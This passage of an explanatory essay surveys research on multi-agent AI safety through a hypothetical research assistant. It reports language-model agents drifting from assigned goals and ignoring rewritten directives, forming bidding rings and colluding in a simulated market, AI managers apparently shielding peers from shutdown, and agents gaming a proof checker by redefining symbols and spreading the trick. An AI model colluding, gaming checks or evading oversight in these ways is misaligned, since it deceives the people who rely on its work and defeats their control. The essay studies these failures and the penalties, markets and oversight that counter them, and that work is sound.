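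The experiments largely matched this theory. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some groups ended on each side, and when 90% did, nearly all groups ended there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups using the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

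Gemma 3 27B could lock in on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. On the question about gender and sex, 35 of these agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

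No agent's model or prompt changed in these experiments, so the group's history alone determined where it ended up. This is the clearest evidence that a whole can change lastingly while its parts stay the same. But "misalignment" in the title means only that a group departs from its own usual choice, whether or not that choice is good by human standards. The agents also had almost no information except the opinions of others, and no separate directives, resources to compete for or work to do.

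Large groups can conform too. In a separate study by De Marzo and colleagues, agents chose between two meaningless options. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that the largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups.

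Models conform much less when a question has a right answer that they can find. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that six models that solved their tasks at least 70% of the time conformed in 10.4% of cases, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Search, Check and Write should therefore be more likely to lock in on a matter of judgement, such as whether a source is trustworthy enough, than on whether a date is correct.

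Lock-in may also be less permanent than the magnet model suggests. Magistrali and Shani (2026) found in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* that interaction shifted a group's borderline decisions, but its average behaviour moved back towards the original level after they removed the agents applying pressure. Their groups ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that also failed to lock in on the question about gender and sex, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

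### When a component's own goal drifts

Measurements of goal drift in single agents concern the other possibility, that a component stops pursuing its directive even though it remains in the prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each agent then received news articles and emails that encouraged the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

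The researchers scored drift by how much the pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters with a plain prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more insistent prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only one, significantly reduced drift in every case.

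A second test is closer to the problem of sub-goals. The agents' goal was to minimise emissions, but the prompt told them to pursue profit first, as a temporary step towards that goal, and to return to low emissions once the fund had reached a target. The longer an agent had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell old ones, even after 64 quarters. Failing to sell was generally the larger problem. The agents seemed better at making new decisions correctly than at undoing earlier ones.

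Arike and colleagues use the term "intrinsification" for the underlying risk that a system adopts a means as a permanent goal. Their test shows that a sub-goal can outlast its purpose, but not how one emerges, because the agents received the temporary goal from the prompt.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense. The more nonsense an agent had in its history, the worse it did afterwards. This suggests that agents imitate their own past behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

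Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini did.

The results changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the history also contained a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

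Some models also ignored a change in the directive itself. Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its prompt to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

Inheritance was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over. An agent can also drift from its directive without departing from what people would want. In this experiment, the prompt told the agents to put insured patients first, while patients' deaths and messages urging them to treat the sickest first put pressure on them to deviate. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient up the queue got a worse score.

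Each of these agents worked alone and chose between only two goals. The inherited drift still matters for teams, because their members constantly read one another's records. If an engineer replaced a drifting Write with a better model but let it continue from the old log, the new model might drift too, even though it would have followed its directive if it had started afresh.

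## Which designs keep the components working for the original purpose?

Replacing a Write component that drifts from its purpose won't help for long if the assistant's design gives the replacement the same incentives. The designers could instead give all the components one objective, charge them for the resources they use, penalise them for breaking rules, or choose components that are unlikely to go wrong together.

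### One objective for everyone

Suppose the designers replace the three directives with a single one, to get the highest possible user rating. Search then no longer gains by taking compute from Check if this makes the answer worse. The best support for this approach is the neutral test by Nakamura and colleagues. In a team with a joint objective, a private channel gave the two agents sharing it no detectable advantage, at least in a single round of decisions.

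The drawback is that Check loses its independent aim. Suppose users give 100 points to an answer that looks right and 60 to one in which they notice an error, while the delay from removing a false claim lowers the rating by 5 points. If half the users would notice the error, leaving the claim in lowers the average rating by 20 points, so Check removes it. If only one in ten would notice, leaving it in lowers the average by 4 points, so a Check that maximises ratings leaves it in. Under its original directive, Check would have removed the claim in both cases. Its independence matters most when the rating fails to measure what the designers wanted.

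Independent aims can go wrong too. If Check earned a point for every false claim it removed, it would benefit from Write's mistakes. Write could add a few obvious errors for Check to find, and in return Check could pass the rest of the draft quickly. Scoring Check on its accuracy would remove this incentive, but someone outside the team would have to establish which claims were false.

A checker may also be biased even if it doesn't share a score with the agents it checks. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI managers may assess other agents inaccurately if they think a poor review could get those agents shut down.

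Components that share a reward can still compete for credit. In Holland's systems, many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that any rule could then gain by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made the system perform worse. Their remedy was to give every reward a clear owner.

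### Prices and property rights

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running computer systems as markets. They argued that trade and prices could combine many local decisions into effective behaviour overall. In these "agoric" systems, the user ultimately pays all the costs. They wrote that if the user also owns the machines, the currency circulates inside the system, where it should provide information that helps coordinate the work. In such a market, Search would have to pay for its twentieth source, which would give it a reason to stop earlier.

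Eric Baum built a learning system called Hayek on this principle. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes it as giving each agent a motive to improve the whole system's performance. The agents are small programs that use their own money to bid for the right to act on a puzzle, based on their estimates of the puzzle's value after their move. As in Holland's bucket brigade, each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Successful agents create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. Agents also pay a small tax on computation, and the system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

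Hayek has three basic rules. Some agent owns everything of value, trades are voluntary, and money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays another receives. Trades between agents therefore cancel out when we add up their profits. If $\pi_i$ is the profit of agent $i$, $R$ is the reward from outside and $T$ is the tax, then

$$\sum_i\pi_i=R-T$$

An agent could still profit from another's losses, but rational agents refuse trades that lose money, and irrational ones go broke. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that in the long run, only agents that work with others to earn money from outside survive. They contrast this with Tierra and Eurisko, which didn't enforce property rights, so Tierra's parasites and Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic prospered.

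Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems of copying a stack of 200 coloured blocks, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. Baum and Durdanovic found better evidence that the system's rules matter when they broke them. When they chose each winner at random, with higher bids only improving the odds, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. When agents could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving hard problems. When money leaked out too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

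These rules can't correct a flawed reward. In the rating example, where one user in ten notices the false claim, a component that sends the draft at once earns 96 points on average and Check earns 95, so Check loses the auction and eventually runs out of money. If half the users noticed, sending the unchecked draft would earn only 80 points on average, and Check would win. A market for the assistant would therefore have the same problem with rarely noticed errors as a single objective based on ratings.

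### How a bidding ring works

A winner in Hayek pays its own bid, so it has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to it. Suppose a block of compute is worth 50 to Search, 40 to Write and 10 to Check. Search would do best to bid just over 40, but it has to estimate what Write will bid. If its estimate is too low, Write gets the block even though the block is worth more to Search.

In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, each component does best by bidding its true value, without having to guess what the others will bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the block is worth 50 to Search and the next-highest bid is 40, Search can bid 50 and pay 40. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price and might lose the auction. A higher bid would change the outcome only if another component bid more than 50, and Search would then pay more than the block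 is worth to it.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, used this auction to train societies of simple agents that sell one another the right to act. The winner's payoff is

$$U=r+\gamma b_{\text{next}}-b_{\text{second}}$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $b_{\text{next}}$ is the highest bid in the next auction, $\gamma$ discounts it, and $b_{\text{second}}$ is the second-highest bid in the current auction. Chang and colleagues prove that if every agent bids the true value of its action to the whole society, no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. The society then also acts in the best possible way.

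This rule doesn't conserve money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. An agent can therefore bid far too much at no cost to itself, which misleads the agents that act before it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble and prevent it by giving every agent a copy. An agent and its copy value the right to act equally, so the top two bids match and the buyer pays what the seller receives. In a test where the only reward came at the end of a chain of moves, societies without copies failed to find the best policy. In another test, a society with copies adapted faster to a change in rewards than a single learner that could choose from the same skills.

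But the proof covers only one agent changing its bid at a time. If Write agrees not to bid, Search pays 10 for the block instead of 40, saving 30 units that the two can share. Economists call such an alliance a bidding ring. If they split the saving evenly, Search gains 25 instead of 10, and Write gains 15 instead of nothing.

The second-price rule makes the ring more stable. Search still bids 50, so Write could win only by bidding more, and it would then pay 50 for a block worth 40 to it. If winners paid their own bids, Search would have to bid just over 10 to save money, and Write could break the deal by bidding 12 and gain 28. In a second-price auction, the deal is more likely to fail because Search could refuse to pay Write its 15 units after getting the block. Write could then punish Search by bidding its true value next time.

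The ring does harm by making the price too low, even though Search would have won the compute anyway. When components sell one another the right to act, each component pays the one that acted before it. That earlier component would now receive 10 for work worth 40, and a useful component could go broke as a result.

Copying each component makes a bidding ring harder to form. With two copies of each, the honest bids are 50, 50, 40, 40, 10 and 10. Four components must then cooperate to bring the price down to 10, and each gets a quarter of the 40 units gained. But copies may cooperate easily because they reason alike. *Economy of Minds* extends Hayek to language-model agents that all run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. If such agents could talk to each other, they might agree on their bids, as the sellers in the simulated market agreed on price floors.

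### Penalties for collusion

Designers can also forbid rings and penalise components that form them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether this requires more than a written rule. They had pairs of language-model agents run competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round of this Cournot market, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and greater total output of a product lowered its price. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could see past prices and quantities. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each concentrating on a different product.

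The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts forbade it. In the third, a program checked the market data for signs of collusion and imposed published penalties. The penalties started with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits. The program could also suspend a firm temporarily, and firms could regain good standing if the market became more competitive.

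The idea behind the penalties is that collusion shouldn't pay. Let $\Delta\pi$ be the extra profit from collusion, $p$ the chance of a penalty and $S$ its expected size. A self-interested agent has no reason to collude if

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi$$

For example, the ring between Search and Write gains 30 units. If the designers catch one ring in four, the penalty must be at least 120 units.

The researchers rated the signs of collusion in each run from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), with 90 runs per condition:

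| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the rating for all six combinations of models, but the written ban had no reliable effect. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the written ban than without any rules.

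The results may overstate how much collusion the penalties prevented, because the program penalised some of the patterns the researchers used to rate collusion. Agents that learned to avoid these patterns would be rated less collusive even if they found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may exploit fixed thresholds. Average total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, which is consistent with stronger competition, but fines may explain part of the fall. The agents also received a notice about their status and the penalties in every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

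Enforcement also had to remain active. The program penalised or warned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total. It had no stake in the market and applied its rules automatically. This may be hard to reproduce if components have to enforce the rules on one another.

### When agents report cheating

A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that some agents will report cheating without being asked. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a language that lets a computer check proofs. The first agent to submit an accepted proof permanently claimed the problem, and the system added the proof to a shared library. The prompt included a warning that any attempt to get round the check would earn no credit.

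The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in about an hour. Then one discovered that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that the grader would accept a proof of something trivial. Others learned the trick from the library, and in less than half an hour the group had used it to get the grader to accept fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents dismissed the rules and cheated, and five more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 resisted by auditing the library, warning others, staging a boycott or filing complaints. The other 62 never noticed. Nobody read the complaints during the run, though the agents thought they were going to the organisers. One of the five agents that first refused reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

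The condition for deterrence helps explain why the reports didn't stop the cheating. They made cheating easy to detect, but cheaters faced no penalty, so agents still gained by cheating, however many others complained. Honest agents also lost by waiting, because cheaters were claiming the remaining problems. The DeepMind researchers draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom to recommend treating the library as a shared resource, with graduated penalties and rules that the agents help to make. But they designed the experiment to study collaboration, not penalties, so it doesn't show whether acting on the complaints would have stopped the cheating.

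In the July incident, by contrast, no agent tried to alert a person. The DeepMind agents may have spoken up because they believed they could contact the organisers directly, though the models and tasks also differed.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading once other agents have seen it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, and nearly all copied a cheat labelled as accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Designers who want to contain a cheat therefore have a reason to remove it from shared records quickly.

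The prospect of an audit may not deter agents either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined single agents whose coding tasks included a test that contradicted the specification. When the researchers mentioned an auditor, DeepSeek considered detection in 53% of the episodes in which it cheated, up from 18%, and Qwen in 62%, up from 17%, but neither cheated less. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and they told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them. For these tasks, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the threat of an audit.

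### Can diversity prevent collusion?

If models differ this much, designers might prevent collusion by mixing them. Eric Drexler, Miller's co-author, argued more broadly for relying on many different systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites his 2019 argument that very advanced abilities are more likely to come from many AI services with limited tasks than from a single agent. Drexler also argued that designers can avoid collusion among such systems by giving them different training, information and roles, and by making it worthwhile for one system to expose another's errors. An alliance to deceive people would then be fragile, because a single honest member could reveal it.

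The strength of this argument depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose an alliance needs five reviewers to stay silent, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all five stay silent only about 3% of the time. But if they all respond identically in half of cases and independently in the rest, the figure rises to about 27%, and adding more reviewers can't reduce it below 25%.

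Agents that run on the same model, as nearly all those in the July incident did, are especially likely to respond alike. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour could be dangerously correlated across such agents. But using different models doesn't guarantee independence, because they can respond similarly to the same incentive. In the experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang, agents on a wide range of models learned to approve work they hadn't seen.

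Mixing models had no reliable benefit in the Cournot experiment. Without rules, pairs of firms run by models from different companies had an average collusion rating of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs run by the same model. But both firms always had profit as their goal and neither could gain by exposing the other, so the experiment didn't test the different roles that Drexler considers important. The secret-tool test by Zeng and Rudzicz is more encouraging, since GPT-4.1 seldom formed an alliance when it chose a partner running on a different model that usually refused.

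In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea of playing very capable systems off against one another. He argued that they could learn to coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, even if they had different goals. People can't reason reliably about that code, so they couldn't join such an agreement, and the systems might cooperate only with one another.

DupocBot can cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own, which supports part of this objection. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts raises another difficulty. Giving components different aims could create new reasons for them to ally, because components with different preferences often have something to trade.

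However, programs like DupocBot can cooperate only if they know enough about each other, so Drexler's proposal is more plausible if designers can limit what the components learn about one another. Yudkowsky's objection is about systems that may overcome such limits. Experiments with today's models can't show conclusively how those systems would behave, but the experiments are more relevant to a research assistant built now.

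Diversity can also make useful cooperation harder. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. The research assistant could run Check on a different company's model and allow it only to receive a draft and return a list of errors. Check would keep its separate aim but have less opportunity to bargain.

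### Combining the defences

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose four layers of safeguards in case artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task people routinely do, first emerges from a network of specialised agents. The layers are rules for a market in which the agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, oversight of the network, and regulation from outside. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, but argue that the combination would be robust if the failures of its parts were largely uncorrelated.

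Some of the market rules would charge agents for the burdens they place on others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding largely redundant text to a shared database, but little for adding new, verifiable information. A similar fee could discourage Search from filling Write's context window. Tomašev and colleagues also want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, since the compute used for safety checks could otherwise put them at a disadvantage. Limits on how much compute any agent or group may accumulate would address the risk that Search gradually takes over the assistant.

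They also suggest that agents deposit a stake before important tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. If the overseer caught only one ring in four, Search and Write would have to deposit 120 units, more than the assistant's entire hourly compute. If it caught three in four, 40 units would be enough. Stakes are practical only if the overseer is good at recognising collusion.

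*Institutional AI* and *Distributional AGI Safety* differ on how much to tell the agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules and penalties so agents can see why complying is in their interest. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, so they recommend hiding the thresholds and changing them. Designers could publish the penalties but hide the thresholds, though an honest agent would then find it harder to correct its behaviour.

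Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. They also warn that the plan needs some central enforcement, which people or a group of agents could take over. In the research assistant, a supervisor that can fine Check or cut its compute would be a more useful ally for Search than Write is.
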